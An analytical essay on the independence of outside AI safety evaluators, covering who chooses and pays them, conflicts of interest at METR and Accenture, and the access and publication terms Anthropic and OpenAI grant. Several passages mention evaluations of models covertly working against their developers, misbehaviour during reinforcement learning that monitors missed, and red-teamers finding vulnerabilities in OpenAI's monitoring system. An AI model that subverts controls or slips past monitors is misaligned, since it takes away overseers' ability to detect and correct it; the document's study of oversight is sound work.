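None of these studies shows that an AI evaluator has given a false pass. Most third-party evaluators report what they found without issuing a formal verdict on release, and the developer decides. An evaluator could still help a client by testing less thoroughly or by softening a sentence in the summary. The temptation would be greater if a law required an auditor's pass before a release, because each verdict would then be worth more to the developer.

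AI evaluators have very few potential clients. Twelve companies have published a safety policy, and only some of them build the most capable models. An evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, whereas an average New York vehicle-testing station did about 600 tests a year and would lose little if one driver went elsewhere. Koivula and Tlaie note that many AI assessors are small and may come to rely on regular contracts from a single company. Assessors' staff may also have a personal stake, because they own shares in a developer they used to work for or hope to work for one later. Paying fees centrally would not remove that stake.

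Random assignment also works less well when there are few qualified evaluators. If only three organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons, each will probably meet the same developer again, whoever assigns them. Changing evaluators often would also take up time, because a new one may need months to learn a developer's systems. For complicated work such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

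The lack of an agreed measurement is a more serious obstacle. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same outlet with the same equipment, and a large difference from the auditor's figure was good evidence of a false report. But two honest evaluators of an AI model can get very different results, as METR's estimates of 11 and over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check would then reward an evaluator for copying the re-checker's methods, including any mistakes.

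A second evaluator could still re-check the more factual parts of the work, such as whether the first ran the tests it described, whether the published score matches the logs, and whether the misuse filter was switched on. These checks would make it harder to invent results, but evaluators would keep most of their discretion.

Another possibility is to test the evaluators themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the agent reports it. With AI, a government body could train a model to have a hidden dangerous ability, mix it in with ordinary models, and count how many evaluators found it. The body would know the right answer in advance, which it would not when re-checking a real model. But the test would measure only the ability to find the sort of flaw someone had thought to plant, and an evaluator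 who recognised the test could work harder than usual.

Many AI evaluators were founded to reduce the dangers of AI, and for them *h* may be large. An evaluator who believes that a false pass could contribute to thousands of deaths has more reason to refuse one than a garage owner testing a car with a smoky exhaust. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey even though Anthropic could have vetoed publication, which is some evidence that such motives matter. The Gujarat audit firms had no comparable mission, so their conduct is a poor guide to METR's.

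A mission can also make an evaluator more lenient. An evaluator needs access to new models to do any good, and the developer controls that access. Even an evaluator that takes no money may therefore drop a minor criticism to keep the access it would need to make a major one next year. This may be the right decision on any single occasion, but an evaluator that makes it repeatedly could end up about as lenient as one that wants the fees. And even if strict evaluators never soften a verdict, a developer can ask someone else. Commercial firms are also likely to enter the field if audits become compulsory, and the newest of them will need clients as badly as a first-year inspection station does.

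Reputation also gives commercial firms a reason to be honest. An auditor's approval is valuable only if people believe it, so a careful firm may be able to charge more. Duflo and colleagues say there is some evidence of this even in Gujarat. They also think reputation works better in markets with a few large auditors, but that recent American history shows it isn't enough without regulation. Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had much to lose when it failed to challenge Enron.

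Also, an evaluator's reputation suffers only if people find out about its mistakes. A company with false accounts eventually runs out of money, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may be on sale for years without anyone using it that way. Meanwhile, the evaluator who wrongly passed it will look as good as one who was right. If a false pass on such a model has a 2% chance of being discovered, and the client is worth $2 million, the evaluator would have to risk losing more than $100 million before self-interest alone kept it honest. Developers, however, learn within weeks which evaluators are difficult.

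Accurate audits also need consequences for clients that fail. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while those slightly over the limit mostly carried on as before. If an AI developer could publish a reply to an honest failing verdict and release the model anyway, better incentives for auditors would give the public more accurate information, but not necessarily a safer model.

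## How AI evaluators are chosen and paid

When NPR published *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in late September 2026, no law required outside evaluation of AI models, so developers decided which outsiders saw a model before its release. That month, six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, pledged at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but each could choose its own.

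Some developers pay evaluators a fee, as Anthropic does with the consulting firm Accenture. Governments fund their own institutes. Investors back commercial evaluators such as Vals AI, which raised $40 million in August 2026. METR relies on donors. That same month, it announced commitments of about $71 million raised over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into AI risk research (Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026)).

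Developers also give evaluators free access to models and credits for running them. A thorough evaluation can involve thousands of long attempts at a task, and without credits the evaluator would have to pay for each one.

| Evaluator | Who selects it for unreleased models | Who pays | Other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Developers | Donors | Free access and credits, personal relationships, advice on safety policies |
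| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture sells services built on Claude and has a similar partnership with OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers | UK government | Unconfirmed |
| Apollo Research | Developers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Transluce | Developers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Goodfire | Developers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

An unconfirmed entry is not a sign of a conflict of interest.

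### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring embedded evaluators into the company. Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as the first, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Embedded evaluators can also verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, so Faculty's role could include compliance checks, which hardly anyone performed a year earlier.

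Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, citing the "importance and urgency" of the task. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, about 15 times what METR received in 2024. The investment could include training and tools, so the figure doesn't show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Anthropic.

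Accenture and Anthropic were already doing business together. In December 2025 they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic (2025)). In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product powered by Claude. Accenture also expected its business with its main AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double within a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

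An evaluator in this position could lose more than its testing fee by reporting bad news. Suppose Faculty found that Claude often exceeds its authority when it runs software inside a company. Anthropic might respond by giving some of its consulting business to another firm. Even if Anthropic didn't, Accenture would have to explain the finding to clients who were paying it to install Claude. An evaluator that only tested models would not have this second problem.

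There are practical arguments for choosing Accenture anyway. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it would struggle to keep a team inside every major developer. Accenture is much larger and knows how businesses use AI. Its other clients include OpenAI, with which it announced a similar partnership a few days before the Anthropic one (Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025)). This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, though not on the AI industry as a whole. Faculty also had experience working with AI labs before the embedded role, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition*.

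Neither argument explains why the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not acknowledge the potential conflict, an omission NPR reported. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. The companies could at least have said whether Faculty's staff are kept apart from the consultants who sell Claude, and whether the staff's bonuses depend on that business.

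Anthropic says that funding for evaluators should in the long term come from "pooled or government sources" rather than direct payment. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this idea to the company's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. Until then, Anthropic plans to work with different evaluators on different terms. The Accenture deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic is discussing a trial with METR and other non-profits in which they would use their own money (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*). A lenient evaluator will be easier to spot if several evaluators on different terms examine the same things at the same company and publish separately.

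### The researchers' conditions for independence

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives their three minimum conditions:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
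- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- The evaluator accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to meet the first condition, since it is a separate company with its own shareholders. It doesn't seem to meet the second, because the joint business group and 30,000 trained staff suggest that the partnership is significant even to a firm of its size with many other partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also contrasts the business group with this condition. Whether the arrangement meets the third depends on the contract.

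The three conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator. The signatories therefore accept, at least as a minimum, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat's pollution audits. They may have thought that a stricter condition would leave too few evaluators, or that no other funding was available.

A ban on contingent pay stops the crudest kind of influence, such as Tarn offering its evaluator a $500,000 bonus if Tarn-2 passes. But Tarn could still pay the same fee whatever the verdict and hire someone else the next year if it disliked the result. Renewing the contract only if the verdict is favourable is arguably a reward of the kind the signatories want to forbid, but Tarn would never write that condition down and could always give another reason for switching evaluators. A fixed contract of several years that Tarn could end only for misconduct would help more, at least until the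 last year, when renewal would again be at stake.

### METR's donors and personal ties

METR says it does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. It does accept access and tokens (the units of text by which developers measure and charge for model use) from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It has also advised developers on their safety policies. If METR later checks whether a company follows one of those policies, it may be slow to notice faults in its own advice.

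Most of what outsiders know about METR's personal ties comes from METR itself. NPR quotes METR as saying that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the evaluation in question have "close personal relationships" with such staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) praises this candour but thinks the problem is worse than METR suggests. Gyges argues that METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably have to withdraw if they were held to the legal standards for an accountant's independence. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

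The comparison with accountants is fair, but accounting has far more qualified people to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI evaluators, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in the safety of engineered systems, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met the people they assess. METR says it recently adopted a conflict of interest policy that balances "required skills and potential bias". A firmer rule could stop evaluators from assessing companies where they own shares or have close friends or family, without excluding them from the field, though METR might be too small to follow it every time.

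David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. In September, the writer Kevin Bass made a more detailed allegation, that Anthropic shares given away by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim but did not assess whether it was true. It cites Forbes, which reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated that the stake was worth $500 million. Moskovitz said he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

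METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This does not fully answer the criticism, because a foundation that holds shares in Anthropic is neither an AI company nor an executive of one. However, such a holding could soften a verdict only if METR expected the foundation to punish it for criticising Anthropic. Bass considers METR's reviews of the company suspiciously positive, yet in May METR wrote that Anthropic had not published enough evidence for its conclusion on automated research. The holding is worth disclosing, but it is not evidence that METR has changed a finding. METR could settle part of the dispute by publishing how much of its income comes from donors with large stakes in the companies it assesses.

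### Why unpaid evaluators still need goodwill

METR has acknowledged a more direct conflict of interest, writing that its work with unreleased models and its use of AI products without paying for all the computing power give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

If Tarn stopped giving METR free credits, a donor could pay for METR to use Tarn's public models. But if Tarn refused to share Tarn-2 before its release, no donation could replace that access. METR lists 22 risk assessments and evaluations, and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three, marked as having no company involvement, all concern DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download.

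Tarn could put pressure on a strict evaluator without expelling it, by giving it two fewer days for the next test, answering its questions slowly, or inviting a friendlier group first. Each could have an innocent explanation, so the evaluator would find it hard to complain. The evaluator might also worry about its donors, who probably give partly because it can examine models that others can't. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that it matters whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report, as well as whether the auditor is paid.

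A paid contract can protect an evaluator better than free access does. If Tarn has signed a three-year agreement, the evaluator can insist on access for all three years, whereas Tarn can withdraw free access whenever it likes. Non-profits could demand the same guarantee without taking a fee, but they are often too weak to get it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

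### Disclosure under AEF-1

Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for their work. It includes a list of questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions of an evaluation. Readers can use the answers to decide how much weight to give a result.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to assess Astra before the model's release. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, then received only four days.

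The disclosure gave readers a reason to treat a reassuring result cautiously, but it did not get SecureBio more time, and the evaluation went ahead under conditions well short of what the standard recommends. If many evaluators published the same details, readers could distinguish a developer that always allowed four days from one that allowed 20.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is less useful than disclosing a short deadline. Readers who learn that SecureBio had four days can guess that it missed things, but knowing that some METR staff have friends at Anthropic doesn't tell them whether METR's verdict would have been harsher without those friendships. An evaluator may also feel that admitting a conflict is enough to deal with it. Disclosure works best if someone can act on it, for example by assigning a different evaluator.

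### Alternatives to payment by the developer

Suppose an evaluation of Tarn-2 costs $3 million. Under the present system, Tarn chooses the evaluator, and either Tarn or a donor pays. The alternatives change who chooses, who pays, or both.

With a pooled fund, Tarn and its competitors would each contribute money, and the fund would select and pay the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million for a company that spends $20 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which evaluators qualify, approve their methods, and replace any evaluator that had worked with one company for a set period. Independent management is partly meant to ease the competition-law concerns that can arise when rivals pool resources.

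This plan's weakness is that contributions are voluntary. If the fund's evaluators delayed two of Tarn's launches, Tarn could stop paying. Its competitors might not object, because they would also prefer lenient evaluators. The fund's managers would then have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor with a single client, except that they would have to please several clients.

Developers could not opt out of a levy. A legislature would set the rate, a public agency would collect the money, and the agency or an independent body would pay the evaluators. Tarn would owe its share however strict the evaluators were.

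But a levy only determines who pays. If Tarn could still choose among evaluators paid from the levy, strict ones would get little work, so evaluators would have as much reason as before to please it. A government can also pressure evaluators by cutting their budget, and it may want to if it sees its AI companies as important to the economy or to competition with other countries. A federal levy in the United States seems unlikely soon, since the White House accord relies on voluntary steps.

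If a regulator assigned evaluators, Tarn would also lose the choice of evaluator. The regulator would license qualified organisations, pick one to evaluate Tarn-2 and set its fee, and Tarn would have to accept the decision. A similar reform worked in Gujarat.

Current American proposals mostly go no further than licensing evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit how they manage risk. Fathom, which helped to draft the bill, argues that without government oversight such organisations could come to depend on AI companies for income and "start rubber-stamping stuff". AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under this and similar schemes, developers would typically still select and pay their auditors. A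 licence sets a minimum standard of quality, but evaluators that meet it could still compete to be the most lenient, especially where the regulator can't measure leniency.

Developers have a serious objection to assignment too. Tarn would have to show an unreleased model and its internal records to an organisation it had not chosen and might not trust with secrets. The same evaluators might work at a competitor the next month. A leak could damage Tarn's business or help someone steal a dangerous model. The regulator could let Tarn reject an evaluator for a stated reason, such as poor security, and could then assign another. The regulator would need enough expertise to tell a real security concern from an attempt to avoid a strict evaluator.

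AI Frontiers favors a law requiring Tarn to carry liability insurance against the harm its models might cause. The insurer would hire an outside evaluator or use its own, and charge Tarn more if Tarn-2 looked dangerous. If it accepted a false pass, it would charge too little and might have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a much stronger financial reason than developers or donors to want an accurate verdict.

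This works less well for the largest disasters, which are the main concern of safety policies. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that Tarn-2 causes $500 billion of harm, and Tarn's policy covers $10 billion. The expected cost is $500 million a year to everyone, but only $10 million to the insurer. A stricter evaluation that cost $15 million and halved the risk would save the public $250 million and the insurer $5 million, so the insurer would not buy it. The insurer would also have no history of such losses to base a price on, and it would pay nothing if a court could not trace a disaster to Tarn-2. Koivula and Tlaie, who want insurers to offer discounts for credible evaluations, acknowledge that the global nature of AI risk makes such discounts difficult and that they would need strong liability laws.

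Insurance could still improve the evaluation of smaller and more frequent harms, such as damage a model does to a customer's systems. For catastrophic risks, a levy combined with having a regulator assign the evaluator deals more directly with the financial conflict, because Tarn would neither choose the evaluator nor control its fee. The evaluator would still depend on Tarn's staff to show it the right logs and answer its questions.

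## What evaluators may examine and publish

Before an evaluation starts, the outside evaluator and the developer agree on which question the evaluator will answer, what it may see, how long it has and what it may publish. These terms determine which departures from the developer's safety policy the evaluator can find, and which of those the public can learn about. A favourable report is evidence only about the question the evaluator examined.

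Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Tarn has broken its policy. An evaluator with access to all of Tarn's records has an 80% chance of finding a breach if there is one, so a clean report should lower the reader's estimate to about 8%. If Tarn shows the evaluator only a quarter of the records, and a breach is equally likely to be in any of them, the chance of finding it falls to 20%. A clean report should then lower the estimate only to about 26%. If Tarn picks a quarter that it knows contains no breach, the estimate should stay at 30%.

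### Access to the model and access to the company

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to a model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts to the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further.

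Evaluators with little access can miss a dangerous ability. If Tarn-2 refuses a question about a pathogen, a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. A version without refusals would help to settle this, as would more time to design tests for this model, fix faulty ones and repeat them. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025.

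Charnock and colleagues write about tests for dangerous capabilities. Someone checking whether Tarn followed its policy would need to read its minutes, dated logs and messages, and talk to its staff, because even white-box access to Tarn-2 wouldn't reveal that the chief executive had rejected the advisory group's advice.

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have had to draw their conclusions from the incomplete set.

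They also had more material than three people could read. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis "to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access would not have fixed this without more people or more time.

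### A review that Anthropic could have vetoed

METR reviewed only one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found the published evidence on automated research inadequate. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, although it noted that they might have shown that the risk of automation in those fields was very low. METR's conclusion covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

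The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a document with some of the non-public evidence. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and sent the company its finished drafts about seven weeks later. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of its report. METR had gone further in its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which it read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, including five passages that Anthropic removed before publication.

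Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could say whether it had done so. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. Anthropic used neither power.

The terms also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was doing the review, which made the veto less dangerous than it sounds. If Anthropic had blocked publication, outsiders would have noticed that a review they had heard about never appeared. If the review had been secret, they couldn't have known whether a finding had been suppressed or no review had been commissioned.

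A veto can influence a report even if the developer never uses it, since an evaluator may soften a criticism to get the rest published. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One of the two said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October.

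Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

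The replies do not rebut the whole allegation. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied wanting approval of the whole text, but that does not rule out wanting control over parts of it. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers anything the evaluator learned inside the company, such a clause would give the developer something close to a veto over every finding based on internal evidence.

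Evaluators may also hold back even when no contract requires it. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They said this worry had affected their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, though readers cannot tell how.

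### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. It also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

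METR may publish its analysis of Anthropic's level of risk, incidents and practices. "Practices" is broad enough to include whether the company follows its safety policy. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

The exclusions could still keep important information from evaluators. If a new design let Claude reason in a form that people couldn't read, METR would need to know about the design to assess the risk. The exclusion for legal privilege could matter more to anyone checking whether decisions depart from written policy. When a company is unsure whether a release complies with its policy, it may ask its lawyers, and their answer could be the most revealing document about whether it does.

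Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it acknowledges the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, whereas banks must accept examiners.

METR's terms are also better than those of Anthropic's other evaluators. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access and publication rights. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access, and in October METR was the only organisation in it. SecureBio was in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

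Starting new evaluators on restrictive terms lets Anthropic find out whether they can keep secrets. It also gives Anthropic the most control over the reports of evaluators with the shortest track records, whose judgement readers have the least reason to trust.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. It described them as the first phase of its embedded assessments.

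| Evaluator | Question | Duration | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI may redact confidential information; rules on what employees say |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests and monitors miss? | Unconfirmed | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
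| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training that could help to correct or align it? | Unconfirmed | Will publish some findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

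In a reinforcement learning run, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. METR can sample saved versions of the model from the run, read records of its attempts and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR decides what to prioritise within the run. OpenAI is very unlikely to have chosen its largest run because it expected to find nothing there, but misbehaviour in other runs is outside the scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

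Such narrow work can be productive. In a separate exercise, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 22 October.

Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that strong tests do not elicit such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide relevant code, training data, test results and access to unreleased models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but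 has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo may talk only to employees on a list that OpenAI approves, though it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. The day before Anthropic announced its own arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

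Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose Tarn had the same rule, and an engineer told an evaluator that her team had skipped a required test. The evaluator could publish this if the test logs confirmed it. If the logs were outside the agreed scope and Tarn refused to attest to the claim, the evaluator could report only the refusal and its effect on the findings. Readers would know that some information was missing, but probably not that it concerned a skipped test.

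The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer could be wrong and a false accusation in a public report would be hard to undo. But the developer can refuse to confirm a true statement as easily as a false one. A fairer rule would require Tarn either to confirm the statement or to give the evaluator evidence against it.

### Altman's pledge and the critics

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is far more than the ordinary user access most evaluators had at the end of 2025. The table compares Apollo's terms with the two arrangements at Anthropic.

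| | METR's review of the February report | METR at Anthropic from October | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One section of a risk report | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Staff it may talk to | Staff in a shared chat channel | Employees generally, who are free to share most information | Employees OpenAI approves |
| Developer's control over publication | Veto and redactions | Redactions in listed categories | Redactions of confidential information, attestation for what employees say |

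Critics of OpenAI's agreements focused on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's chat system. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in access in the week he left, and that colleagues couldn't tell him why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

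Employees' chat messages are valuable to an evaluator because people write them before they know what an evaluator will ask. Suppose Tarn gives an evaluator its final safety report, which describes the filter as adequate. In chat, the evaluator might find a message from two days earlier in which an engineer said she had broken the filter in an afternoon. Chat also contains legal advice, personal matters and plans unrelated to safety, so a developer has reasons to restrict access to it. If employees knew that evaluators were reading their messages, some would probably share their doubts elsewhere. Searching only channels about the model under review would avoid much of the trouble.

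Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected to how much control OpenAI kept, reporting that in many cases OpenAI could approve each member of an evaluator's team and the staff they spoke to. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation would require the same access as an employee, including to records the developer would prefer to hide. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step.

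Zvi Mowshowitz makes the criticism that matters most for divergence, which is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The four questions OpenAI announced support him, since they all concern how models behave or how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. If OpenAI's leadership released a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, none of the evaluators would be looking for the evidence. One of them might hear about it from an employee, but the finding would be outside its scope, and in Apollo's case the attestation rule would also apply.

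Transluce's intended follow-up comes closest to a compliance check, because OpenAI plans to share information on how test results inform its decisions to release models. Transluce could then learn whether an alarming result affected a decision. To say whether that decision complied with the safety policy, its scope would also have to include the policy's requirements.

OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learned. OpenAI added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and that there was a process for getting company statements about things evaluators had learned informally.

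Standards are indeed lacking. Charnock and colleagues observe that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and the White House accord didn't say how independent reviews should work. OpenAI therefore had no rule to follow, but Altman had already pledged more than any rule required. Anthropic had also shown a month earlier that a developer could give an evaluator something close to an employee's access. In OpenAI's favour, Apollo can publish its conclusions without the company's approval, whereas SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval. Starting with short pilots is also reasonable if the later agreements are wider.

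### The developers' case for secrecy

Both companies worry that evaluators working inside one developer could take its secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues give this concern some support. They note that people who work with several developers may unintentionally pass on know-how, and that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help someone work out its size and design. Information about a misuse filter's weaknesses could help an attacker get past it.

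Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Attackers would have reason to put much more effort into breaching an evaluator that holds files from several developers.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a privacy problem as an overlap between what one side needs to know and what the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if each side wants to hide something the other needs to know. Tarn may want to hide its training data, which the evaluator needs to check whether Tarn trained the model on similar tests, and the evaluator may want to hide its questions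 so that Tarn can't train the next model on them.

Reuters reported two precautions under discussion in October. One was to have the developer's employees observe embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for anyone to speak candidly to them. The other was to prevent evaluators from working at another developer while embedded at one. If that restriction applied to whole organisations, METR could not have made its agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic found a solution with fewer drawbacks by separating METR's embedded team from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

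To reduce the risk of leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of every file an evaluator opens. They consider leaks unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risk, though this would take staff time that some developers may not have.

There is a strong case for keeping a model's design and effective methods of defeating its safeguards secret, but a much weaker one for secrecy about compliance. A competitor would learn nothing it could copy from the sentence "Tarn ran the required tests after nine months instead of six". An evaluator may have to read confidential minutes to establish such a fact, but it can usually publish the fact without disclosing the minutes. Trade secrets therefore don't explain why none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check its compliance.

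### What a report should disclose

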